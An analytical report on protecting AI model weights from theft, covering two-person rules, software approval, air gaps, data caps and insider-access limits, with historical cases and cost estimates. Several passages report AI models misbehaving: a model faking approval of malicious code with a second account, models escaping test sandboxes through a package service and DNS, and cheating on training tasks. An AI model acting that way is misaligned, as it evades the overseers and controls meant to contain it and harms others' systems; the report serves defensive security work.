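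A two-person rule assumes that the second person is competent enough to recognise a bad request, independent of the first person, and paying attention. If one trained person misses 10% of dangerous mistakes, two people who check independently will both miss only 1%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and misses 32%, they will both miss about 10%, which is no better than one person checking alone.

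The rule is also weaker against theft than against honest error. If the first person is the thief, only the second person's check remains, so the thief's chance of getting through is 10% rather than 1%, even if the second person is as careful as ever.

### Nuclear weapons and cryptographic keys

The strictest version of the rule protects nuclear weapons. The US Defense Department requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. The Air Force, which calls this the two-person concept, also requires both people to know the safety rules for the task and to be certified under a reliability programme that screens staff and continues to assess them.

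Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, described the principle in 2013: "We don't let people all by themselves do anything." CBS News' *Officials say new anti-leak measures set at NSA* quotes him suggesting that the Pentagon might monitor intelligence workers in the same way.

The US Navy adopted a similar rule for its most sensitive cryptographic keys after John Walker's arrest in 1985. Walker, a Navy warrant officer, had been selling keys to the Soviet Union since the late 1960s, which let Soviet intelligence read the Navy's messages. The Navy's rule, known as two-person integrity, requires two people to handle the keys. The safe has two combination locks, and no one knows both combinations. *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, cites Walker as a precedent for the rule that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals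 intelligence service, later adopted.

A key can also be split mathematically. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is a number s, and a computer picks a random straight line

y = s + rx

which crosses the vertical axis at s. Each custodian gets one point on the line. Any two custodians can draw the line and read off the key, but one alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Curves of higher degree can require three people or more. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, applies a threshold like this to the master key for the domain name system. At each of its two key facilities, at least three of seven appointed key-holders have to take part before the equipment will use the key.

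Splitting an encryption key between people works well when they need the key a few times a year. It is less useful for a model in service, because the computers running the model need the decrypted weights in memory all the time. Splitting the key would protect stored copies of the weights but not the copy in use.

### The NSA after Snowden

The NSA's experience is the most relevant to AI developers because it tried to introduce a two-person rule across a large computing organisation. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. As a system administrator, he had broader access than ordinary staff.

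General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, announced the rule within weeks of the first news stories about Snowden's leaks. He told Congress that anyone copying data from a secure network to a portable device would need a second person present, Tim Sampson reported in the Daily Dot. A few days later, according to Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013), he described a broader rule that would require a second check whenever any of the agency's 1,000 system administrators tried to reach sensitive information. By July the agency was also locking its server rooms and requiring people to enter in pairs. Alexander said in Aspen that there were about 15,000 sites to fix, and that some of the small ones had only one administrator.

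Techdirt complained that the rule would mainly make whistleblowing harder. That is a real drawback at an agency whose secrets may include wrongdoing. It matters less for model weights, since an employee who wants to expose a dangerous model can do so without publishing its weights.

In 2016, at Congress's request, the Department of Defense Inspector General visited four sites to audit seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA had begun after the leak. The auditors judged that the agency had only partially implemented two-person access to data centres and machine rooms. Staff followed a consistent process for deciding who could enter, but the auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites, and the agency had no guidance on managing the keys. Even if two people entered a room together, as the rule required, either could open a rack while the other was busy.

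The NSA had no overall plan for the 40 measures and no way to determine whether each was complete. In June 2015 it told Congress that it had finished 34 of them, but the auditors found that some of these were only partly done. One measure was supposed to reduce the number of people with privileged access, but the NSA could not show how many there had been originally because it no longer had the manual spreadsheet it had used to count them. The number rose after the agency set a new baseline.

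A senior NSA official told the auditors that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks. The agency asked the auditors to rewrite that passage to emphasise urgency, and called its progress "a good news story". The agency did have to act quickly after a serious leak, and its network was enormous, but urgency doesn't explain why it reported unfinished work as complete two years later.

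The audit was classified when the agency received it, and the public learned of the findings only after it was declassified, as FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported in June. The problem continued. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* for April to September 2018 listed two-person access to data centres and equipment rooms as "not properly implemented", among significant findings still outstanding. ClearanceJobs' *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (2022) describes a later report from that office that listed the same item in almost the same words.

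The repeated wording may mean that one recommendation stayed open, and neither document gives the number of rooms that failed. But an intelligence agency with a large budget and a painful reason to succeed had not fully implemented its two-person rule about eight years after announcing it. A regulator should therefore give a developer credit for the rule its staff actually follow, which may be weaker than the one in its security policy.

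AI developers have an easier task in some respects. They keep weights in far fewer than 15,000 places, and software can refuse every request made by only one person, whereas a locked room is secure only if people close the door and the racks.

### How a second person can weaken vigilance

A rule that everyone follows can still fail if each person relies on the others. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were supposed to load twelve unarmed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber for a flight to Louisiana, where the missiles would be retired. They took the wrong rack from storage, so six of the missiles had nuclear warheads. The crews that worked in the storage area, moved the racks and loaded the aircraft all failed to check the missiles properly, and the bomber's navigator inspected only the unarmed rack. The aircraft stood overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons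 require, then flew to Louisiana, where a ground crew noticed the warheads. They had been missing for about 36 hours before anyone realised.

Minot is imperfect evidence about two-person rules. The crews thought they were handling unarmed missiles, and official reviews put much of the blame on a long decline in attention to nuclear work after the Cold War. Nobody can say how carefully the same airmen would have worked if each had been the only check. But several groups could have caught the mistake by looking at the missiles, and the number of checks may have made each one seem less important.

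The political scientist Scott Sagan had warned of this three years earlier in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which argued that adding guards could make a nuclear site less secure. Guards may shirk if they expect colleagues to do the work, and backup systems that look independent may all fail from a single cause. Managers who feel better protected may also take greater risks. Finally, every new guard is another person who might help a thief.

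Shirking by approvers is probably the biggest danger when a two-person rule controls access to weights. An approver at an AI company may see thousands of honest requests and never a dishonest one. Refusing a request holds up a colleague's work immediately, while careless approval almost never has a visible consequence. Under those conditions, many people would start approving requests without reading them.

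Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. Automated monitors flagged training tasks that a model could complete by cheating, and people had to judge each flag. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, so the faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Unlike these reviewers, the second person in a two-person rule may have to suspect a colleague of theft, which might make them more alert or more embarrassed to object.

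A developer can measure its approvers' attention by sending them fake bad requests, much as airports test baggage screeners with projected images of weapons. If approvers let through 10 of 40 fakes, the rule stops at most about three-quarters of lone thieves, and probably fewer, since a real thief knows the approver and can write a more convincing request.

A developer can address Sagan's point about extra insiders fairly simply by choosing approvers who cannot reach the weights themselves, but these people may not understand the research well enough to judge a request. A teammate would understand it, but is more likely to be the requester's friend. For the most sensitive copies, a developer could require approval from both a teammate and a security officer, though each request would then need three people.

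### Approval by software

Under a two-person rule for model weights, the second person is at another computer rather than in the room. In the system described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to weights logs in with a physical security key and writes a justification. The software blocks access until a second person approves the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited time.

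At a nuclear weapons site, the second person stays and watches the work. Anthropic describes approval before access begins but does not mention anyone watching afterwards. An employee with a good reason to open the weights could therefore get legitimate approval and then try to copy them. Other controls, such as the limits on how fast data can leave the cluster, would then have to stop the theft.

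In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic extended its description of the rule to "other sensitive resources" as well as weights, and withheld part of the description for public safety reasons. The rule was still on the company's list of controls in August. According to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls listed without identifying which six. A regulator would have to see the unredacted text to judge how strong the rule is, and would probably want to test the system too.

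### What the rule stops

Software approval is most useful against an employee acting alone. Suppose 100 people can request access to the weights, and 1 in 1,000 people in such jobs would steal them given the chance. The group has about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one potential thief, but only about a 0.5% chance of containing at least two, who would still have to find each other. The rule also creates a record with two names, which may deter someone who hopes to go unnoticed.

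The calculation assumes that each thief decides independently, but real conspirators recruit accomplices. Walker recruited his friend Jerry Whitworth, his brother and his son. Whitworth had access to keys and kept supplying them after Walker retired from the Navy. An intelligence service could likewise bribe or threaten two employees at an AI company. That would be harder than recruiting one, because either employee might report the approach to the company's security team, but it is well within the abilities of the states that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

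A thief may not need a willing accomplice to get around a two-person rule. According to a 2014 NSA memo to Congress, a colleague entered a password on Snowden's computer at his request, and Snowden captured it. Snowden had earlier denied stealing passwords. The physical keys that Anthropic requires make this trick much harder, but they don't stop an employee from lying in the justification for access.

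The rule also helps against a hacker who has taken over one account, but how much depends on who can approve a request. Suppose the hacker has a 2% chance of taking over any given employee's account. If one particular colleague has to approve the request, the hacker has only a 2% chance of controlling that colleague's account. If any of 50 colleagues can approve it, the chance of controlling at least one of their accounts is about 64%. A developer can restore most of the protection by having the software pick the approver at random and limiting how often someone can ask again.

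A hacker with one stolen account could also send a plausible request and hope that an honest colleague approves it. The colleague can prevent this by phoning the account's owner to check. The call would not stop a dishonest employee, who would confirm the request.

| Attack | Effect of software approval |
|---|---|
| One employee acting alone | Stops it if the approver spots the bad request |
| One stolen account | Usually stops it if the approver checks who is asking |
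| Two employees working together | Does not stop it, but leaves a record |
| An approved user who copies the weights | Does not stop it without other controls |
| A flaw in the approval software | Does not stop it |
| A program that already has access | Does not stop it, because no one has to ask |

The last two rows of the table matter most against skilled hackers. Training and serving a model require programs that read the weights continuously, and nobody can approve each read. A hacker who takes control of such a program can read the weights without asking anyone for approval. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. This gives hackers fewer accounts to exploit, but some programs must keep their access while the model is running.

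Someone who can change the approval software could remove the check or approve their own request, so the developer needs a two-person rule for changes to that software as well. Anthropic requires additional reviews of some changes to code that handles weights and security systems, and uses Claude to help review the routine ones. This saves time, but if Claude also wrote the change, the writer and the reviewer may overlook the same flaw, much as Sagan worried that backups may fail for the same reason.

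An approval system can also be fooled if it counts accounts instead of people. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5, running without its usual cyber safeguards, submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The model then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. Strangers could register accounts on that project, whereas a company that issues its own accounts is much harder to fool this way. But employees now let AI agents act through their accounts, so a developer should require both the request and the approval to come from a person with a physical key.

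A developer's two-person rule does not automatically bind the cloud companies that house its computers. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent protections, including approval controls for model deployments and defences against their own insiders.

### What the rule costs

Schneier estimates in *Protecting Against Leakers* that two-person control can double personnel costs. That is plausible when the second person has to be present throughout, and it would be true of the small NSA sites with a single administrator. Having the second person approve requests on a screen should cost far less.

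No developer appears to have published the staff time or delay involved, so any estimate has to start from assumptions. Suppose employees make 50,000 requests a year, and their time costs $500 an hour, or about $1 million a year per employee. An approver spends three minutes on each request, the requester waits 15 minutes, and the access then lasts four hours.

| Use of staff time | Hours per year | Cost per year |
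|---|---|---|
| Reading and approving requests | 2,500 | $1.25 million |
| Waiting for approval | 12,500 | $6.25 million |
| Watching each session, as the nuclear rule requires | 200,000 | $100 million |

The figure for waiting is probably too high, because most people can do something else for 15 minutes. The figure for watching is harder to reduce. A lower-paid employee could watch instead, but might not understand enough to notice a theft, and 200,000 hours is still the full working time of about 100 people. Watchers must also stay attentive through hours of work that is nearly always innocent, so the extra $100 million could buy much less protection than it seems to.

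Staff time may not be the largest cost. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's revenue, a lost month of sales was worth about $285 million. At that rate, if the rule delayed a major release by one day, the lost profit would be about $9.5 million, which is more than a year of ordinary approvals would cost. This could happen if a training run failed at night and no approver was awake. Keeping one approver on duty at all hours takes about five people, although a company with offices in several time zones needs fewer night shifts.

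Companies often let a senior engineer override the rule in an emergency. An override saves time, but a thief can use it too, particularly if staff routinely call ordinary delays emergencies. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the improvements it still had to make to its security controls. The developer can limit the damage by alerting several people whenever someone uses an override and having one of them review it the same day.

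A developer that objected to the cost would need better figures than these, which it could collect cheaply. The approval software can record when each request arrives and when someone answers it, so a few months of records would show how long people wait and how often they use the override.

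## Air-gapped clusters

An air gap protects against a hacker who takes over a program that already has access to the weights, because it removes the network connection the attack depends on. A two-person rule doesn't stop this attack.

A true air gap rules out wireless and indirect connections as well as cables. If the cluster is joined to an office network, and one machine on that network can reach the internet, the cluster is not air-gapped.

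People use the term more loosely than this. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, OpenAI called "airgap" an "underspecified term" and said it preferred flexible isolation that lets AI systems work offline. Its criticism of the term is fair, because three weaker arrangements are easily mistaken for an air gap.

| Arrangement | What can leave over a network | What can enter over a network |
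|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Nothing | Nothing |
| One-way link pointing inwards | Nothing | Anything |
| Cap on outgoing data | A fixed amount per day | Anything |
| No internet access | Anything, but only to the company's other systems | Anything from those systems |

A one-way link is a cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data physically cannot travel back. It gives nearly as much protection against theft as an air gap. A hacker could send malicious software in, but would get no replies and could not use the link to bring the weights out.

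A cluster that merely lacks internet access is much less secure than an air-gapped one, because it still exchanges data with the company's other computers. A hacker who controls one of those computers may be able to use it to reach the cluster.

### How a cap on outgoing data works

A cap on outgoing data slows theft because model weights are large. If a model's weights take up 2,000 GB, a thief could copy them out in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the cluster can send out only 10 GB a day, the same theft takes 200 days. That gives the developer time to notice, and by the end the model may no longer be ahead of freely available ones.

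A thief can shorten this by rounding the weights first. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and a version rounded to 4 bits usually works almost as well, so the thief might need only 500 GB, or 50 days. But using the whole allowance would crowd out the company's own traffic, and someone would probably investigate. If legitimate traffic takes 8 GB a day, leaving 2 GB for the thief, even the smaller file takes 250 days.

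The cap has to apply to the total data leaving the building. If each of 10,000 servers had its own allowance, an attacker who controlled them all could send 200 MB from each and have the full 2 TB. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests outgoing cables that physically cannot carry data quickly, so that the limit holds even if an attacker controls every computer inside. It also suggests using several independent devices to measure how much data leaves.

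In 2025, Anthropic described its own limits as "preliminary" and expected to tighten them over time. It has not published the actual rate, so outsiders can't tell whether stealing a model from Anthropic would take hours or months.

### Why a public model needs a connection

A model that serves millions of people over the internet cannot be air-gapped, because its answers have to reach them. It is more useful to ask how much data must leave the cluster to deliver those answers.

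Suppose 20 million users each receive 2,500 word fragments a day, at about 4 bytes each. That comes to 200 GB a day, enough to move the 2 TB of weights out in ten days. A 10 GB cap would shut the service down.

Redwood Research proposes shrinking the answers by having the developer put a weaker model, whose theft it could accept, on both sides of the boundary. The strong model's cluster then sends only the information needed to correct the weaker model's predictions. Redwood optimistically guesses that this takes 0.1 bits per word fragment. At that rate, answers for the 20 million users would total only about 0.6 GB a day, and sending out the weights at that volume would take almost nine years. Even if the scheme needed ten times as many bits, the answers would fit under the 10 GB cap.

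This is promising but speculative. Redwood estimated about a 25% chance that such a scheme could cheaply prevent theft by anyone who did not physically enter the data centre, and about a 60% chance that the effort would at least be a useful line of defence. The example also covers only text. Images and video take up far more space, and a weak language model wouldn't help compress them.

### Which stages could be isolated

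Storage is the easiest stage to isolate. Nobody is using a backup copy, so a company can keep it on encrypted drives in a vault. But the company first has to collect the stray copies. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that AI labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own computers.

Air-gapping a training cluster is harder but possible. A training run takes in a huge amount of data and sends out very little until it finishes, when someone can carry the weights to another cluster on an encrypted drive. The main obstacle is that companies may want to spread a large run over several sites, which would have to exchange updates constantly.

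The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of 43 controls meant to stop the most capable states by 2028 or 2029, puts the weights in "enclaves" inside an air-gapped network and keeps each enclave within a single building. It also caps the data that can leave an enclave over the network, and anything over the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. The chapter on *Security architecture* says that training across distant sites may be infeasible under these rules, and suggests that sites could synchronise once a day by exchanging drives. Under a cap of 10 GB a day, sending a single 2 TB update to another building would take 200 days. Using a courier would be much faster, but training would still be very slow.

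Internal research is the hardest of the three stages to isolate. Researchers run many small experiments, constantly install new software and increasingly rely on AI systems to write their code. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that isolation would require research teams to be "embedded inside of data centers in Iowa" or wherever else the machines are (quoted in a TechCrunch article that Ammon News republished as *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the…*, 2026).

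Adler may be a bit too pessimistic. Intelligence agencies extend their classified networks over dedicated encrypted lines to secure rooms in ordinary cities, and an AI company could do the same. The air gap would then surround the whole network, including every room with a terminal, and guards would have to protect all of it.

Isolating these stages does little to protect a model that is already on sale, because a thief can target the copy of its weights in a connected cluster. An air gap mainly protects models that the company has not yet released or never will, and versions without safeguards. These are some of the most valuable targets, since no one outside the company has anything comparable yet.

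### OpenAI's offline training

OpenAI has moved part of the way towards isolation, though to contain its models rather than to prevent theft. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI agents are going rogue* (Shao, 2026) counts this among more than 100 incidents involving several labs. On 20 September, another OpenAI model escaped and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

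Both environments were already supposed to be offline. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the November statement and OpenAI's earlier reports, explains how the models got around this. In July they went through an internal service that fetched software packages, and in September through a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses. In each case the cluster had no direct internet access but could reach a service that did, and an air gap rules out that kind of indirect connection.

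The September incident also shows how much a cap can limit theft. Monitoring software detected the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. In that time, a thief with a 10-gigabit connection could have copied 2 TB of weights five times, but only about 1 GB under a cap of 10 GB a day.

OpenAI has since given its models a large store of saved web pages to use instead of the live internet, and put three layers of barriers around the models. These barriers would also hinder a thief. But they only cut the research cluster off from the internet, which is less than an air gap, and they stop applying once a model is released to staff. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.

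The change is probably more important as evidence about cost. According to the TechCrunch article, employees at frontier labs had insisted that training models offline was nearly infeasible. OpenAI announced that it was training offline about a month after the September incident, and Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before that. Nobody outside the labs knows yet whether models learn as well from saved pages as from the live web. Still, a developer that told a regulator offline training was impractical would now have to explain how OpenAI manages it. In its own gross disproportion test, OpenAI could count only the extra cost of moving from offline training to a full air gap, because it has already paid for the rest.

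### What isolation costs

No AI developer appears to have published the cost of air-gapping a frontier cluster. The nearest figures come from government purchases of isolated computing. In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon a ten-year contract, reportedly worth about $600 million, to build a private cloud for American intelligence agencies. In 2024 the Australian government announced that it would spend A$2 billion over ten years on a top-secret cloud, also from Amazon.

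These sums cover computers, staff and buildings as well as isolation, so they overstate the cost of the air gap itself. They also pay for much less computing than a frontier developer uses. But they're small compared with the roughly $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spending, which suggests that construction cost is not the main obstacle.

Delay may be a bigger burden. Microsoft told Bloomberg in 2024 that it had spent 18 months getting GPT-4 to run in an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies. The service opened more than a year after GPT-4's public release, and the model was static, so it could read users' files but not learn from them. Part of the delay should not recur, because later models can use the same facility. Nevo and colleagues included complete network isolation in their SL5 measures for weights, and RAND's advice to start on it early makes sense if even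 a finished model takes this long to move.

An isolated cluster also costs more to run. Staff have to inspect everything that comes in, keep local copies of all the software, and repair machines on site because a supplier's engineers cannot log in remotely. If this took 200 extra people at $500,000 a year each, it would cost $100 million a year. Slower research would quickly cost more than that, because a lost month could cost a company like Anthropic about $285 million in profit.

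Adler doubted that the safety benefits justified the burden on a company that isolated its data centres "unilaterally". That worry is weaker if a regulator imposes the same rule on every company.

### Isolated networks that attackers have breached

The best-known breach of an isolated network, one with no internet connection, took place at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Malicious software called Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, reached the plant's control computers. Someone probably carried it in on a removable drive, perhaps unknowingly. The software is thought to have wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges.

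In 2008, an infected flash drive brought spying software onto the US military's classified networks. The security company ESET studied 17 families of malware built to attack air-gapped networks and reported in 2021 that all of them relied on USB drives. When air gaps fail, it tends to be where people carry data across them.

These cases are less discouraging for model weights than they look, because a thief has to get a very large file out of the network. The Natanz case doesn't show how to do that, since sabotage only requires getting a small program in. Spies who did get data out of isolated networks were usually after documents, which are tiny by comparison. The quarter of a million American diplomatic cables that Chelsea Manning copied from a classified network in 2010 reportedly took up about 1.6 GB, which would pass through a 10 GB daily cap in about four hours.

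However, an employee with a drive can defeat both an air gap and a cap. A pocket-sized drive can hold 2 TB and takes about half an hour to fill at 1 GB per second. A cluster that depends on physical media also gives people a daily reason to carry drives in and out. The company therefore needs searches at the door, disabled ports and a two-person rule for every transfer. Without these controls, the air gap could make insider theft easier.

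### What an air gap adds to a cap

Unlike an air gap, a cap leaves a hacker connected to the cluster, who might tamper with the cap itself or wait out the 200 days. Redwood Research points out that someone inside the data centre could also run the model there without taking the weights out. The developer could at least cut off that access once it found out.

An air gap also gives more protection to secrets too small for a cap to block. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that some of the techniques behind a model can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. An air gap would stop a hacker from reading the files that describe these techniques, but an employee could still reveal them in conversation.

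For the weights alone, an air gap may add fairly little protection beyond a cap. Suppose network attackers succeed 30% of the time, and a good cap reduces this to 3%. A developer that installed the air gap first could credit it with the full 30-percentage-point reduction. With the cap in place, the air gap can reduce the success rate by at most 3 points, at almost the same cost. The cap is much cheaper and also works on connected clusters, so it should come first.

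The 3% would be too optimistic for the states that SL5 is meant to stop, which can be patient and may be able to compromise the equipment that enforces the cap. If the cap reduced their success rate only to 15%, an air gap could remove up to five times as much risk. The benefit of an air gap therefore depends heavily on whether the cap is built into the cables or is a software setting that a skilled intruder could change.

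## Limits on which researchers can reach the weights

An air gap does little to stop an employee who carries a drive out of the building. A more direct protection is to let fewer employees reach the weights, which a developer can do in three ways:

- cut the number of people who are able to copy the file
- have everyone else use an interface that never reveals the weights
- divide the work, so that staff see only the files and plans of their own project

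In October 2024, Anthropic published security plans to replace permanent access to the weights with temporary access, give researchers tools that work "without direct access to model weights", and set separate permissions for each role. It also planned to plant fake weights that would raise an alarm if anyone opened them.

### Fewer people who can copy the weights

If each person independently has a chance p of being willing to steal the weights, the chance that a group of N people includes at least one potential thief is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table uses a p of 1 in 1,000, the figure assumed earlier for two-person rules.

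| People who can copy the weights | Chance of at least one potential thief |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 86% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 20 | 2% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first cuts in access. Going from 2,000 people to 100 lowers the chance by about 77 percentage points, while going from 100 to 20 lowers it by 7.5. The 80 people removed in the second cut are also likely to need access more than the 1,900 removed in the first, so the case for moderate limits is much stronger than the case for severe ones.

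The formula fits employees who decide to steal for their own reasons better than it fits foreign intelligence services. An intelligence service can look for researchers with access who have debts or relatives it can threaten, and a smaller group is easier to research. But a developer can watch 20 people far more closely than 2,000, so a small group is probably still safer.

### Which research needs the weights

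Very few researchers need their own copy of the weights. Developers don't seem to have published figures on how many do, but the work researchers do gives a fairly good idea of who could use an interface instead.

| Work | What it requires | Is an interface enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing what a model can do | Answers to prompts | Yes |
| Designing training tasks | Answers and scores | Yes |
| Training a model further | A program that changes the weights | Yes, if the new weights stay on the cluster |
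| Making a model run faster | A dummy file of the same shape, then the real weights to check accuracy | Mostly |
| Studying how a model computes its answers | Numbers from inside the running model, and sometimes the weights | Mostly |
| Repairing a failed training run | The weights and the other saved data from the run | Not always |

The study of how models compute their answers, called interpretability, is an awkward case because the numbers it uses can reveal the weights. A typical step inside a model takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a grid of weights W, and produces a new list:

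y = Wx

Someone who sees enough pairs of x and y can solve for W. If x and y each have 10,000 numbers, W contains 100 million weights, and 10,000 suitable pairs are enough to calculate them all. A model produces that many pairs while processing one long article.

However, this shortcut doesn't reduce the amount of data a thief has to collect. Those 10,000 output lists contain 100 million numbers, as many as the grid. A daily limit on what the interface returns therefore works like a cap on the data leaving a cluster. If each researcher can receive 1 GB a day, one person needs at least 500 days to collect a 500 GB copy. A hacker who controlled 50 researchers' accounts could do it in 10 days, so the developer also needs a limit on the whole group's daily total.

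A bigger weakness is that many researchers run their own programs on the cluster. If a program can read the weights, so can the person who wrote it, even if the access policy forbids it. The developer can allow only approved operations, but new research often needs an operation that nobody has approved yet. The developer can instead let researchers run any code and check its output, which is more flexible but easier to get around.

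### What insiders have taken

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the best-documented recent theft by an employee of a leading AI company, though it did not involve weights. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing confidential information in 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he took thousands of pages, including material on the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models.

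In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stood. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding was sentenced to a year in prison minus one day and had to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

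The judge thought the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", in the words of Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This is not very reassuring, because a disorganised thief still took thousands of pages from one of the world's richest technology companies. A sentence of under a year may also do little to deter someone who could sell a model to a rival for millions, although each trade secret count carries a maximum of ten years.

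The other recent case is still an allegation. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in the company's executive conference room. According to the complaint, as described in Kanchwala's *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (2026), staff found the device behind a television, hidden in toilet paper, with its contents encrypted. The engineer had joined in July 2025 and had no authority to attend meetings in that room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng.

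Two cases are too few to show how often insiders try to steal weights, but they suggest that limits on copying weights leave a good deal exposed, because documents and conversations are also valuable and much smaller than weights. Dividing projects protects documents and conversations better. It might have left Ding with fewer documents to take, depending on what his own job required. It would help less in an executive conference room, since executives have to discuss every project.

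Some developers are dividing their offices. Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI has put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in parts of its offices and hired people from the CIA. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. In its stock market filing, Anthropic warned that people had applied for jobs under false identities, and that states or competitors could pressure employees after they joined.

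### Which insiders Anthropic's policy covers

A developer can also make the insider problem look smaller by defining it narrowly. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* introduced the exclusion of "sophisticated insiders", who have or can request access to systems that process weights. It also excluded any insider that a state had compromised, and promised "robust controls" only against "basic" insiders, who have no such access. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

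Anthropic called the change minor. Critics pointed out that the company made it about a week before announcing that the standard was in effect, and that outsiders could not tell how many employees the new wording excluded.

Anthropic's models run in the data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A LessWrong post argued that Anthropic was probably not meeting its own policy, and noted that the policy covered attacks by "corporate espionage teams". Such a team at one of these cloud companies could reach the machines that hold the weights if an executive backed it.

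An Anthropic employee replied that this threat was outside the policy. The employee argued that anyone with authorised access is hard to defend against, and that a company already has its own reasons to keep that group small and vetted. The post's author answered that this reading would exclude perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas most readers had assumed 50 to 100.

The employee clarified that the exclusion was meant for people with permission to access the weights. Data centre staff who could touch the machines but lacked that permission were still covered, and the employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them. Another participant supported this by saying that Amazon designs its servers so that no Amazon employee can read a customer's data. The author was not persuaded, because skilled attackers have a long history of breaking into hardware they can handle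 freely.

The critics were right about the wording. The policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which could easily cover a technician's access, and the employee could not explain why Anthropic had phrased it that way. The policy also required Anthropic to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the same criteria, which suggests Anthropic never meant to exempt the partners' staff. Anthropic has the stronger case on the danger. A cloud company that stole a customer's model would risk criminal charges and the loss of its other customers' trust, and even the post's author thought an attempt unlikely.

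Under the gross disproportion test, the definition would hardly matter, because theft by someone with access to the machines is plainly foreseeable and so would count. By analogy, a developer could argue that a control against such people costs too much, but it could not use a footnote to exclude them from the assessment.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a much higher aim for models that can automate AI research. Even malicious employees with the greatest possible access, up to the chief executive, should not become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry but does not promise to follow it alone. The company itself plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. Monitoring interferes with research less than restricting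 access does, but it may reveal a theft only after a copy has left the company.

### The NSA's plan to cut its administrators

In August 2013, after Snowden's leaks, General Alexander said that to limit access, the NSA was cutting its roughly 1,000 system administrators "by about 90 percent", The Fiscal Times reported. Software would take over much of their work.

Bruce Schneier agreed with the aim, writing that the best defence is to limit the number of people an organisation has to trust. But in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, Schneier (2013) doubted that anyone could automate 90% of an administrator's job, or that doing so would improve security.

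There is no public evidence that the NSA carried out the 90% cut. The Department of Defense Inspector General did not check that figure, but did explain why the related effort to reduce privileged access failed. In the summer of 2013, the agency removed this access from some users and made them justify getting it back. This was a sensible way to find out who needed access, but the agency then treated the resulting number of privileged users as a reduction instead of a starting point for cuts.

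The same thing happened with data transfer agents, the staff allowed to move files on removable media. They are the closest equivalent to AI company employees who can copy weights. The NSA's list of these agents had become corrupted in the months before the leak, so in early 2014 the agency made everyone apply again. It received fewer applications than its unsupported estimate of the earlier number of agents, and declared the measure complete. The number of approved agents then rose throughout the following year.

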